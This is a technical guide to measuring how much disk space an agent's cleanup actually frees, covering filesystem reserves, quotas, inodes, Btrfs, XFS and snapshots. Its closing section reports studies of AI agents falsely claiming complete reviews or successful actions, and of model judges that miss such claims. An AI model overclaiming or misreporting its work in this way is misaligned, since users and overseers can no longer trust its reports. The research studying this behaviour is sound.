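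This matters if the shared pool of physical space is running out. Each server can then show plenty of available space while the pool is nearly full. On Linux, `lsblk --discard` lists the discard limits of each device, and zeros mean the device doesn't accept discards. Even when a device accepts them, the storage system may assign space in large chunks and free a chunk only when the server has discarded all of it.

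Cloud providers commonly charge for a server's disk by the size ordered, whether or not it is full. At $0.10 per GB per month, a 500 GB volume costs $50 a month, and deleting 300 GB of files does not change that. Providers usually let customers enlarge a volume but not shrink it, so to save money a customer must create a smaller volume, copy the remaining data to it and delete the old one. Deleting files can lower the bill on storage services that charge only for the data stored.

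### Which disk to read

A reading of available space has to come from the disk the user is worried about. An agent often works one layer away from it:

| What the user is short of | Where the agent should look |
|---|---|
| Space on a Mac that runs Docker | df on /System/Volumes/Data, run in macOS |
| Space on a Windows drive that holds a WSL or Docker disk file | The drive's free space in Windows, or `df /mnt/c` inside WSL for drive C: |
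| Space inside a Linux distribution or virtual machine | df inside the guest |
| Space in a thin-provisioned pool | The storage system's own figure for assigned space |
| Money for cloud storage | The ordered size of the volume and the provider's price |

On Windows, the agent should also check which drive holds the disk file. The user with version 4.71 had moved Docker's disk file to drive D:, so even a successful compaction would have freed no space on drive C:. Microsoft's guide to WSL disk space includes a PowerShell script that finds a distribution's disk file.

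An agent in a sandbox may have no access to the host's disk. It can still measure how much space it freed inside the guest, but the user has to measure free space on the host, ideally both before and after the cleanup.

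## Reserved blocks, quotas and inode limits

A cleanup can free blocks on the right disk and still leave the user unable to save a file. The filesystem may reserve the freed blocks for the system administrator, or the user may have reached their quota. A disk can also have plenty of free blocks but no inodes left, or no room for the metadata a new file needs.

### The ext4 reserve

ext4, the standard filesystem on many Linux systems, sets aside a share of its blocks that ordinary users can't fill. The manual page *tune2fs(8)* (Kuhtz, 2025) gives the normal default as 5 per cent. Only privileged processes may use these blocks, which mostly means programs running as root, the administrator's account. An administrator can also give one user and one group access to them.

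Ts'o (2005), in *mke2fs options for very large filesystems*, gives two reasons for the reserve. It leaves room for log files and similar system data, so a logging service can keep writing after ordinary programs have filled the rest of the disk. It also prevents the slowdown that occurs when the last 5 to 10 per cent of the disk fills and the filesystem has to fragment new files.

The reserve is usually why used plus available space is less than the size df prints. In *Tracking Down Deleted-But-Still-Open Files*, the full /tmp had a size of 4.9G, 0.3G more than its used space. A reserve of five per cent would be about 0.25G, which accounts for the gap, allowing for rounding.

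An older version of the kernel's ext4 code, of which Osmocom hosts a copy, shows the calculation:

available = free − reserve, or zero if free space is smaller than the reserve

Suppose a 100 GB filesystem has a 5 GB reserve and 99 GB in use. Ordinary users can fill only 95 GB, so programs running as root must have written at least some of the data. An agent first deletes 3 GB and then another 3 GB:

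| | Used | Free | Available | Percentage in df |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the cleanup | 99 GB | 1 GB | 0 GB | 100% |
| After deleting 3 GB | 96 GB | 4 GB | 0 GB | 100% |
| After deleting 6 GB in total | 93 GB | 7 GB | 2 GB | 98% |

The first 4 GB only refill the reserve. After that, each gigabyte the agent deletes adds a gigabyte of available space. The whole cleanup can therefore be accurately reported as "6 GB released", which is the space the deletion freed, or as "2 GB more available", which is how much more an ordinary user can now store.

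After the first 3 GB is deleted, the "used" column falls by 3 GB, which rules out a snapshot or an open file still holding the data. An agent that checks only available space might conclude that one of them does.

On Linux, `stat -f` prints both free and available blocks. The difference between them equals the reserve only when free space is at least as large as the reserve. At the start of this example, the difference is 1 GB, but the reserve is 5 GB. Running `tune2fs -l` on the disk device shows the reserve itself. Cloudera's *Decrease Reserve Space* gives an example with 36,628,312 reserved blocks of 4,096 bytes, or about 150 GB.

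Writing a test file is a poor check of free space if the agent runs as root. Unix Tutorial's *Free Up Reserved Space in Filesystems* points out that root can still write to a filesystem that shows as 100 per cent full. The agent's test would therefore succeed even though the user's next download would fail.

### Lowering the reserve

An administrator can change the reserve without reformatting the disk. Cloudera recommends lowering it from 5 to 1 per cent on disks that hold only data for its storage clusters, with a command such as `tune2fs -m 1 /dev/sde1`. On the disk with the 150 GB reserve, this could immediately add about 120 GB of available space.

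The command changes a setting and deletes nothing. The number of free blocks is the same before and after, so the extra available space is not a cleanup result. Unix Tutorial describes this as a way to "free up" reserved space, and an agent could easily copy that wording into a report.

If an agent lowers the reserve and also deletes files, the whole rise in available space can be wrongly credited to the deletion. Suppose the agent in the example deletes 6 GB and then lowers the reserve to 1 GB. Available space is now 7 − 1 = 6 GB, so df shows a rise of 6 GB, the same amount the agent deleted. The deletion alone would have given the user only 2 GB. The agent should report the change of setting separately, with the old and new values, so that the user can reverse it.

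Lowering the reserve also has a downside, though it depends on the disk. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Reserved block count for Large Filesystem* writes that even a reserve of zero won't affect performance much, unless the filesystem stays more than about 95 per cent full for long periods while programs create and delete many files. A disk of archived videos may not need the 5 per cent reserve, but there is more reason to keep it on the disk that holds the system's logs, and an agent should ask before changing it.

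### User and project quotas

A quota limits how much of a filesystem one user, group or project may fill. A project is a set of files and folders that an administrator has marked with the same project number. According to *mke2fs(8)*, the manual page for the command that creates ext4 filesystems, turning on the quota feature sets up user and group quotas by default, and project quotas if the filesystem supports projects.

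Someone on a shared server can therefore see 400 GB available in df and still get the error "Disk quota exceeded". The command `quota -s` shows that user's usage and limits. An administrator can list the same figures for every user with `repquota -s`, or for every project with `repquota -P`.

A user quota counts files by owner, wherever they are on the filesystem. If an agent deletes 10 GB of build files that belong to a colleague, df may show 10 GB more available, but the user's quota usage doesn't change. The agent can avoid this by using `find -user` to find the user's files before deciding what to delete.

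Many quotas have a soft limit as well as a hard one. The user may exceed the soft limit for a set period, often a week, after which the system refuses new data until usage falls below the soft limit. Suppose the soft limit is 40 GB, the user is using 48 GB, and the period has run out. Deleting 5 GB frees that much disk space but leaves the user at 43 GB, still unable to write. As with the ext4 reserve, the first part of the cleanup gives the user no usable space, but here df does not show the reason.

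Project quotas are an exception to the rule that df describes the whole filesystem. On ext4 and XFS, another common Linux filesystem, running df on a folder with a project limit normally shows that limit as the size, while running it on a folder outside the project shows the whole filesystem. The agent should therefore run df on the folder where the user's program failed to write.

### Running out of inodes

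Every file needs an inode, and ext4 creates a fixed number of them when someone formats the disk. The default ratio is one inode for every 16,384 bytes of disk space. Engelhardt (2009) proposed adding this ratio to the manual, and the sample configuration in *mke2fs.conf(5)* uses the same figure. At that ratio, a 100 GB filesystem has about 6.1 million inodes.

If every file on that disk took up one 4,096-byte block, the inodes would run out when the files occupied 25 GB. The disk would still have more than 70 GB free, but any attempt to create a file would fail with "No space left on device", the same message that a disk with no free blocks produces.

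Real disks reach this limit when they hold huge numbers of small files, such as cached web pages, login sessions or software packages. The package files in pnpm's container test averaged roughly 10 KB each, and a disk filling with files of that size would run out of inodes before blocks. Directories and symbolic links use inodes too.

`df -i` reveals the problem by showing inodes in place of blocks. GNU df can also print both limits together:

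```
df --output=target,avail,iavail /
```

Running as root doesn't help here because, according to *statvfs(3)*, no filesystem reserves inodes for root. Programs can still add data to existing files, so a service may keep writing to its log while users can't create even an empty file.

To fix this problem, an agent needs to count files rather than measure their size. Deleting 500,000 one-block session files frees only about 2 GB, but it also frees 500,000 inodes, which makes the disk usable again. An agent that sorts folders by size would probably delete a 40 GB video instead, which frees only one inode. GNU du's `--inodes` option counts inodes instead of space, so an agent can use it to find the folders with the most files.

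The number of files deleted can overstate the number of inodes freed, just as their size can overstate the space freed, because an inode stays in use while another hard link points to it or a process has it open. The measured gain in inodes is the rise in available inodes between `df -i` readings taken before and after the deletion.

Ts'o warned in 2005 that nobody can add inodes to an existing filesystem. According to the current *mke2fs(8)* manual page, enlarging the filesystem does add inodes, but the ratio of bytes to inodes is fixed when the filesystem is created. A disk formatted for large files, with one inode per mebibyte, has only about 95,000 inodes per 100 GB. If they run out, its owner may have to copy everything to a newly formatted disk.

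### Btrfs chunks

Btrfs has no fixed number of inodes, and `df -i` normally prints zeros for it, which an agent shouldn't mistake for exhaustion. Btrfs can still run out of room for metadata, because it assigns large sections of the disk, called chunks, to either file data or metadata and stores each kind only in its own chunks. Once it has assigned the whole disk, it can't create another metadata chunk, even if the data chunks are half empty.

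Btrfs' *Troubleshooting pages* describe a 4 GB filesystem being filled with one large file. Writing fails when `df` shows 2.0G used and none available. Nearly all of the other half belongs to metadata chunks, which contain only 2.22 MiB of metadata, stored twice for safety. An agent used to ext4 might mistake this space for a root reserve, but no setting like the one in `tune2fs` would release it.

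df shows zero available when the data chunks are full, but not when the metadata chunks are full. *ENOSPC while df shows 826.93GiB free* (Mitterer, 2021) reports a case from a university that stores data from the Large Hadron Collider. The storage software kept writing because hundreds of gigabytes appeared to be free. Then writes failed, and the software couldn't start because it couldn't create its lock files.

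A user describes a smaller case on a Fedora Linux forum, in *"No space left on device" But I have free space left*. The command `btrfs filesystem usage` shows the same pattern on both disks:

| | University server | Fedora user's disk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free space according to df | 826.93 GiB | 76.92 GiB |
| Share of data chunks in use | 94.94% | 65.18% |
| Share of metadata chunks in use | 97.06% | 94.86% |
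| Unused space in metadata chunks | 512 MiB | About 420 MiB |
| Global reserve | 512 MiB | 432.16 MiB |

The global reserve is space that Btrfs keeps for critical operations, mostly inside the metadata chunks. On both disks it accounted for all the unused metadata space, so the metadata was full even though the percentages suggested a little room. The server also had only 1 MiB of unallocated space, which Btrfs had not yet assigned to any chunk. An agent should check for both signs, because full metadata chunks are harmless while Btrfs can still create new ones.

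Deleting files still works in this state, but it may not help much. Btrfs normally stores a 4-byte checksum for every 4,096 bytes of data, so each gibibyte of data needs about 1 MiB of metadata. The server held 15.16 TiB of mostly large files, whose checksums would take up about 15 of its 16.51 GiB of metadata. Deleting 100 GiB of such files, if no snapshot held them, would raise df's available figure by 100 GiB but free only about 100 MiB of metadata. Deletion helps far more if it empties whole data chunks, which Btrfs can then reassign to metadata.

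The usual alternative is a balance, which moves data out of partly filled chunks so that Btrfs can release the empty ones. A balance itself needs some space, and the first attempts failed on both disks for lack of it. In the discussion of the server, the Btrfs developer Qu Wenruo recommended deleting data instead. Blaxell (2021) recommended small, regular balances of data chunks to keep about 2 GB unallocated, and warned against ever balancing metadata, because that removes the spare metadata space. Mitterer wrote ten days later that a balance had worked.

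A successful balance lets the user write again, but it deletes nothing and may leave df's figures almost unchanged. An agent that reports only gigabytes freed would have to report zero. It is more useful to report the unallocated space before and after the balance, and whether the write that failed now succeeds.

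## How to measure what a cleanup gained

An agent can rarely predict how much space a deletion will free, because that depends on the snapshots, open files and shared blocks on the disk. But it can measure the result by reading the available space before and after. If it also records details of the items it deletes, it can often explain why the space freed differs from their total size.

### The procedure

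1. Run df on the folder where the user's program failed to write, to identify the filesystem that is short of space.
2. Record the available bytes and the time.
3. List the items to delete, with their allocated sizes, inode numbers and link counts, and ask the user to approve the list.
4. After the approval, take another reading and delete only what the user approved.
5. Check that each item is gone.
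6. Read the same counter again, with the same command.
7. Read it once more after a delay.

On Linux, two commands make up a reading:

```
date '+%F %T %z'
df -B1 --output=source,fstype,used,avail,iavail,target /home/ana/project
```

The output gives the device, the filesystem type, the used and available bytes, the available inodes and the mount point. The device and mount point let the agent confirm later that both readings describe the same filesystem. GNU df doesn't allow --output together with -i, so getting bytes and inodes in one reading requires naming the iavail field. If the disk has run out of inodes, iavail is the counter to compare.

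With `-B1`, `df` prints sizes in bytes. Without it, the unit can depend on environment variables such as BLOCK_SIZE, according to the manual page *df(1)*. Two readings from differently configured terminals could then use different units. On a Mac, the agent can use `df -k /System/Volumes/Data` instead.

The agent should keep its readings and its list somewhere other than the full disk, where saving them might fail.

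Allocated sizes should come from a single run of `du`, or from the `find` command shown earlier for hard links, with `%p` added to print each path. The inode numbers and link counts matter because hard links are harder to detect after a deletion. If a deleted file had a link count of two, the agent can look for its other name with `find -inum`, but only if it recorded the inode number before the deletion.

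A list can go out of date while the user is reading it. A cache folder may have grown, or a program may have started using a file that was unused an hour earlier. The agent should therefore check each item again just before deleting it.

The shell test `-e` can wrongly suggest that an item is gone. It returns false for a symbolic link whose target is missing, even though the link still exists, and also when the agent has no permission to look inside the parent folder. `ls -ld` shows the link itself, and its error message distinguishes "No such file" from "Permission denied". If a cache folder is still there, comparing its inode number with the one from before the deletion shows whether the deletion failed or a program has created a new folder.

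A recursive deletion can also partly succeed. If rm removes most of a 10 GB folder but leaves 1.5 GB of files it had no permission to delete, the removed size is 8.5 GB.

### How long to wait

On many filesystems, deleting an ordinary file returns its space almost at once. XFS does part of the deletion in the background. Wong (2018), in *xfs*, a message to the filesystem's developers, calls this background work inactivation, which includes freeing the blocks that held the file's data and marking its inode as unused.

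XFS used to do all of this before the deletion finished. Moving it to the background made deleting large directory trees faster, but Wong (2021), in *xfs*, called it a "huge downside" that after a user deletes a file, "the space doesn't come back immediately".

At first, df hid the delay by waiting for the background work to finish. This caused a worse problem, because many common programs check free space the same way and would all hang at once. Chinner (2022), in *xfs*, reported that removing a file with many clones could make them hang for hours on slow storage with a full journal (the filesystem's record of pending changes). Chinner's patches started the background work within about 10 milliseconds and stopped df from waiting for it.

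In Debian's *xfs_super.c*, from Linux kernel 6.19.6, a request for free space, such as one from df, still makes XFS speed up its pending work and then returns the current count. Running df again a minute later may therefore show more free space.

Running sync first doesn't solve the problem. The sync command writes pending changes to disk, and Wong's 2021 patch made it also wait for the background freeing, but in the current code an ordinary sync of an XFS filesystem no longer waits for that freeing. The --sync option of df has the same limit, since it only runs sync before the reading. GNU recommends the option mainly for Solaris and warns that it can make df much slower.

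*The SGI XFS Filesystem*, in the kernel's documentation, gives no time limit for XFS to finish freeing deleted files. It does describe a background scan that runs every 300 seconds by default and releases unused space from the extra that XFS often reserves beyond the end of a growing file. An agent that waits five minutes may therefore measure a gain that its deletions didn't cause.

Waiting longer catches more delayed releases but also lets in more unrelated changes, so there is no ideal delay. These are reasonable starting points:

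| What the agent deleted | When to read again |
|---|---|
| Ordinary files on ext4 | After about a minute |
| Ordinary files on XFS | After a minute, then after five more if the figure is still rising |
| Snapshots on Btrfs or ZFS | When the filesystem's own wait command returns |
| Images in Docker Desktop on a Mac | After a few minutes, on the Mac itself |
| Files that a Mac's snapshots may hold | After a minute, then the next day |

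On a Mac, waiting slightly longer is unlikely to help if snapshots hold the files. In the second August 2026 test by The Eclectic Light Company, free space hadn't risen half an hour after the deletion. An agent can't wait that long, so it should finish with the reading it has and give the user the command to take another.

### The balance

A full account of the change in available space has three terms:

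measured gain = space released by the deletions + space released by anything else − space written meanwhile

The first term is the removed size minus the blocks that something still refers to. The second covers events such as an expiring snapshot, a program closing a deleted file, or the XFS scan. The third includes downloads, logs, builds and whatever the agent writes. As before, the equation omits small metadata changes and any blocks that refill a reserve.

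df supplies only the left side. A gain of 18 GB could mean that the deletions released 18 GB and nothing else happened. It could also mean that they released 30 GB while a download took 12 GB, or that they released nothing and an old snapshot expired at the right moment. The agent needs separate evidence to tell these apart.

### A cleanup that removes 40 GB

Suppose an agent deletes items with an allocated size of 40 GB while a software build is running on the same disk.

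| | Change | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed size | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| Blocks that a snapshot still holds | −12 GB | 28 GB |
| A deleted log that a service still has open | −5 GB | 23 GB |
| Files with another hard link elsewhere | −3 GB | 20 GB |
| Files that the build writes | −2 GB | 18 GB |

The deletions released 20 GB and the measured gain is 18 GB, which is less than half of the removed size. The table counts each block once. If the snapshot also held the log, the log's blocks would belong on only one of the two lines, and closing the log would not free them.

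The agent can find most of these amounts with ordinary commands. The open log's size comes from lsof or its entry under /proc, and the link counts in the saved list identify the 3 GB. Running du on the build folder before and after shows the 2 GB. The snapshot's share is harder, because on APFS an agent working only through commands may not be able to read it. In that case it is whatever remains:

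40 − 18 − 5 − 3 − 2 = 12 GB

If the disk has a snapshot from before the deletion, the snapshot is a likely explanation for the 12 GB. But the agent measured only the 5, 3 and 2 GB and inferred the 12 GB as the remainder, so the 12 GB also includes any errors in the other figures and the effect of any cause the agent missed.

The 5 GB will become free when the service closes the log, and the 12 GB when the last snapshot that holds those blocks is gone. The 3 GB will stay in use as long as the files have another name. If nothing else is deleted or written, the gain could therefore reach 35 GB.

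### Estimating background change

Often the agent doesn't know which program is writing to the disk, so it can't measure that program's files directly. Readings of available space from before the cleanup help because they show how fast the space was already changing. The procedure already includes two, one when the agent makes the list and one when the user approves it.

| Time | Event | Available |
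|---|---|---:|
| 14:00 | The agent lists the items | 21.0 GB |
| 14:10 | The user approves the list | 20.0 GB |
| 14:30 | The agent finishes deleting | 38.0 GB |
| 14:35 | The agent reads again | 38.0 GB |

Before the cleanup, available space fell by 1 GB in 10 minutes, or 0.1 GB a minute. If that continued during the 20 minutes of deletion, other programs wrote about 2 GB:

space released ≈ measured gain −

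= 18 − (−0.1 × 20) = 20 GB

The rate is negative because the disk was filling. If available space had been rising before the cleanup, the same formula would lower the estimate. Comparing the last reading with the one from 14:00 instead of 14:10 would give a gain of 17 GB, because it would include 1 GB that the build wrote before the agent deleted anything.

Two readings give an average rate but don't show whether the rate was steady. Suppose a third reading at 14:05 had shown 20.9 GB free. Free space would then have fallen by 0.1 GB in the first five minutes and 0.9 GB in the next five. Over 20 minutes, those rates come to 0.4 GB and 3.6 GB, so the estimate of the space released becomes a range of 18.4 to 21.6 GB. Builds, downloads and backups write in bursts, so a range describes their effect better than a single figure.

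The unchanged reading at 14:35 suggests that no more space is coming back for now, although new writes could also have offset space that was released late. The first explanation is more likely in this example because the build ended at 14:30.

No rate can predict a single large event, such as a snapshot expiring halfway through the cleanup. The agent can check for an expired snapshot by listing the snapshots before and after. It can also reduce background change by reading free space immediately before and after the deletions, and by not running its own downloads or builds in between. It shouldn't stop the user's build to get a cleaner measurement.

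### 13 GiB deleted and 119 GiB released

A gain can be hard to explain even with careful records, as a case from September 2026 shows. The forum post *docker.img was 82% full / 159GB used* is by the owner of a server running Unraid, an operating system for home storage. Docker kept its data in a 195 GiB Btrfs disk image, of which about 159 GiB was in use.

The owner first ruled out large logs, build caches and old images. Docker had 85 unnamed volumes that no container was using, and they held 13.21 GiB of files. Most contained old databases from the monitoring program Prometheus. The owner had mapped Prometheus's data folder one level too deep, so Docker had been storing the database in unnamed volumes. It could leave one behind whenever the owner recreated or updated the container.

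The owner looked inside the volumes, checked each one again just before removing it, and avoided any general prune command. Used space fell by 119 GiB, to about 40 GiB. The drop was roughly 106 GiB more than the size of the deleted files.

The owner then confirmed that all 33 containers, 33 images and 451 Btrfs subvolumes were still there. This check was sensible because an unexpectedly large gain can mean that a command deleted too much.

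In the post, the owner confirmed that the removal coincided with the release of 119 GiB and that Docker's containers and images were intact, but described what had held the additional space as "not confirmed". The owner suggested that Btrfs may already have had a backlog of deleted data and happened to finish clearing it then. A command that lists deleted subvolumes still awaiting cleanup showed none, but the owner ran it only after the drop. The owner wrote that without a record from before the drop, the explanation couldn't be proved.

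In the owner's earlier figures, Btrfs reported about 156 GiB of data. Image layers took up 29.4 GiB, unused volumes 13.2 GiB, and containers and active volumes only a few more. That left roughly 110 GiB unaccounted for before the cleanup began, which is close to the 106 GiB that was later freed unexpectedly. The extra space was therefore probably data that du and Docker had never counted.

The post doesn't mention another possible explanation. Btrfs stores data in extents, which are continuous runs of blocks, and can keep a whole extent in use when a file refers to only part of it. If Prometheus reserved large extents for its databases and then shortened the files, 13 GiB of visible data could have occupied far more space. In that case, the deletions did release most of the 119 GiB. If the owner's backlog theory is right, the deletions released about 13 GiB, and the rest belongs in the second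 term of the balance.

Running two commands before the removal could have helped decide between them. `btrfs subvolume list -d` would have shown any deleted subvolumes still waiting for cleanup, and compsize would have shown how much disk space the volumes' extents occupied. An agent working on Btrfs should save both outputs with its first reading, since neither can be recreated later.

The post also says the whole effort recovered about 125 GB, which is the difference between the first and last df readings. About 6 GiB of that came after the 85 volumes were removed. During that time the owner also moved the live Prometheus database out of the image, but it held only 1.1 GiB. All of these figures describe space inside the disk image, and the post gives no reading for the server's own disks.

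### When the figure does not move

If available space hasn't risen by the second reading, the agent should use read-only commands to find out why. It makes sense to check for measurement mistakes first, since that takes seconds, and search the whole disk later.

1. Compare the device and mount point in the readings, and check that they belong to the disk the user is worried about. An agent inside a virtual machine may have measured the wrong one.
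2. Confirm that the items are gone and that the agent didn't just move them to the Trash.
3. Compare used space with available space. If only used space has changed, a reserve may have absorbed the gain. This check doesn't apply to XFS, which reports the same number for free and available blocks. If available space has risen but the user still can't write, check quotas and inodes.
4. List deleted files that are still open, with `lsof +L1`.
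5. Look through the saved list for files whose link count was higher than the number of names deleted.
6. List the snapshots and compare their dates with those of the deleted files.
7. Search for large files that appeared during the cleanup.

The last check uses the recorded time:

```
find /home -xdev -type f -size +100M -newerct '2026-10-07 14:10 +0000'
```

The `-newerct` test selects files whose inode changed after that time. It finds a newly downloaded file even if it kept an older modification date, but it also lists existing files that someone has renamed or whose permissions have changed.

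The agent can stop looking once the causes it has found account for the shortfall. In the 40 GB example, finding the 5 GB log would not be enough, because 17 GB would still be unexplained.

Some commands from the same tools change the system, including `fstrim`, `btrfs balance` and every Docker prune command. The ZFS preview becomes a real deletion if the agent leaves out one letter. Some of the read-only checks need administrator rights, and an agent without them should tell the user which check it couldn't run.

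After these checks, the agent should ask the user what to do next. A useful question names one action, the space it would probably free, and what the user could lose.

### Why a shortfall doesn't justify further action

A user who approves a list of files has agreed to lose those files. They may have agreed because of how many gigabytes they expected to gain, but that doesn't give the agent permission to free that much space in another way. Each of the obvious next steps has a drawback that the user hasn't considered.

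Restarting a service to close a deleted log interrupts everyone who uses the service. Deleting a snapshot may destroy the only remaining copy of a file that the agent deleted by mistake.

Deleting more files is often the worst response to a shortfall, even though it can look less drastic. A shortfall doesn't show that the user can do without another folder. Deleting more files may also free little space, for the same reasons as before. In the example, the agent removed 40 GB and released 20 GB. To raise the 18 GB gain to 40 GB, it would have to release another 22 GB, which at the same rate means deleting 44 GB more. Without those deletions, another 17 GB might still have become free once the service closed the log and the snapshot expired.

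Docker similarly says it generally doesn't remove unused images, containers, volumes or networks unless the user explicitly asks, even though keeping them can take up extra disk space. The Unraid owner also said that a volume no container is using may still contain something important.

Waiting for an answer can also do harm in urgent cases, such as when a database will stop in ten minutes because its disk is full. The user can prepare for this by approving a second list in advance, with a condition such as "if less than 10 GB is available after the first deletions, delete these as well". The agent can then act at once, and the user has still chosen every item. If there is no such list, the agent should ask immediately and say how little time is left.

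A broad request such as "do whatever it takes to free 40 GB" gives the agent more freedom, but the user may not have been thinking of restore points and running services. Asking takes one message, and a deleted snapshot can't be restored.

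## How often agents overstate what they have done

Most people read an agent's final message and skip the commands behind it, so careful readings help them only if the message agrees with those readings. An agent can take two correct df readings and still report a figure that they don't support. Several research groups have compared agents' reports with evidence of what the agents did in file reviews, customer service, data lookups and programming. None measured how accurate disk-space claims are, but their results are relevant to both parts of such a claim: the work ("I deleted every old build folder") and the result ("this freed 40 GB").

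### Overclaims and honest errors

An agent's record is the commands it ran and the output it received. A report is an overclaim if this record contradicts it. If a report is false but the record doesn't contradict it, the agent has made an honest error.

Suppose an agent deletes 40 GB of files, but a snapshot still holds all of them, so the measured gain is zero:

| What the record contains | What the agent reports | Assessment |
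|---|---|---|
| A du total of 40 GB, and no df reading after the deletion | "Freed 40 GB" | Honest error |
| A cleanup command's own total of 40 GB, and no df reading | "Freed 40 GB" | Honest error |
| The same df reading before and after | "Freed 40 GB" | Overclaim |
| No df reading after the deletion | "I checked with df, and 40 GB more is available" | Overclaim |
| The same df reading before and after | "Deleted 40 GB of files" | True, but leaves out the result |
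| The same df reading before and after | "Deleted 40 GB of files, but available space has not changed" | Accurate |

These labels can depend on how the agent ran its commands, but not on what it intended. If rm prints "Permission denied" for part of a folder and the agent reports deleting all of it, the report is an overclaim. If the agent had told the shell to discard error messages, the same report would count as an honest error, even though the agent's own command hid the errors.

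Either way, the user has less free space than the agent reported. The distinction matters mainly for prevention, because a second df reading would prevent many honest errors but would not stop an agent from misreporting a reading it already has.

### A test with 1,140 file reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks. In each task, an agent must review a large collection of files and write a short report. Three tasks involve code, such as a security audit of a billing service. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks of work.

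The tasks were long but possible. The researchers didn't break any tools, and the files fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. The researchers also asked the agents to describe how they had scoped their review, which gave them a natural place to mention any files they had skipped.

To measure coverage, a program searched the output of each agent's commands for lines that appear in only one of the files. A file counted as "touched" if the output included at least one such line from it, but seeing the file's name was not enough. The test is lenient, because an agent could read one line of a long file and get credit for the whole file.

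Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and report with the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups:

- In an admission, the agent disclosed that it hadn't covered everything.
- In an omission, it didn't mention the gap but made no explicit claim to have read everything.
- In an explicit overclaim, it said it had read files in full when it had not touched at least one of them.

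Smyth and colleagues call omissions and explicit overclaims "misleading". Eleven models did 100 reviews each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 40, because it refused the three code tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 reviews, or 67.9 per cent, the agent left at least one file untouched. The table shows what happened in these incomplete reviews, for all the models together and for six of them:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading |
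|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The 80.4 per cent applies only to incomplete reviews. Out of all 1,140 reviews, 622 were misleading, or 54.6 per cent.

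A model's ranking depends on whether omissions count as overstatement. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention that it hadn't read everything. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted this or falsely claimed to have read everything.

The false claims often hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that the review was partial. An agent searching a home folder for old build files could mislead its user in the same way if it reported a complete search but had skipped the folder holding 30 GB of them.

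These percentages aren't estimates for ordinary cleanups. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic, which makes Claude. An agent that deletes three folders the user named has much less unfinished work to hide than one that reviews 240 files, but searching a whole disk is closer to the 240-file review.

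### The effect of subagents

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further agents that do the work and report back to it. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 reviews and prohibited them in another 600:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
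| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reviews | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reviews by about a third, because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agents almost never said so, and the number of admissions fell from 66 to 12. Some results for individual models are based on very few cases. For example, Claude Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews when it had to use subagents.

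A main agent may not know how its subagents got their results. Anthropic acknowledges in its published assessment of Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a cleanup, one subagent might report "12 GB freed" from a du total, and another might report a rise in the free space shown by df. If the main agent adds the two figures, the total has no clear meaning, though the main agent's own record may contain nothing that contradicts it.

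### Claims of success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked at results instead of coverage. Its main data come from tau2-bench, which tests how agents handle simulated customers' requests, such as changing a flight. A program checks whether the system ended up in the correct state.

Among 9,876 conversations with eight model families, 1,730 ended in failure. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as false successes and phrases such as "I'm unable" as honest failures. A manual check matched this sorting in 91.5 per cent of 200 cases. False successes made up 616 of the failures, or 35.6 per cent, which is about 6 per cent of all the conversations.

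In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could act on the system and check it, 45 to 48 per cent of failures were false successes. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check too, only 3 per cent were. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, as a user can with df, but Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, it had just 15 false successes, and it differed from the other domains in more than the customer's access.

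The rate also varied by model, from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the failed conversations, those steps often included an argument that an action should have worked, but no check that it had.

Some of the false successes in the 45 to 48 per cent may be honest errors rather than overclaims, because the sorting used only the outcome and the agent's closing words. An agent that changed the wrong booking by mistake could be in the same group as one that changed nothing.

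Advani found a similar pattern in AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps such as email and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording to classify their claims. Agents claimed success in 75.8 per cent of the 1,879 failed attempts counted. That count excludes attempts with no entry and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in OverclaimBench. The 75.8 per cent figure is a useful check on the customer-service results, but it doesn't show how often current agents make false claims.

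### Why model judges miss false claims

Companies often use a second model as a judge to decide whether an agent has finished its task. Advani tested five judges on the customer-service conversations and measured their AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. They usually rated honest failures as less complete than false successes, although both groups had failed. The best-scoring judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.58 to 0.64, the best result, when Advani removed the closing message. Giving it the full task requirements didn't help further.

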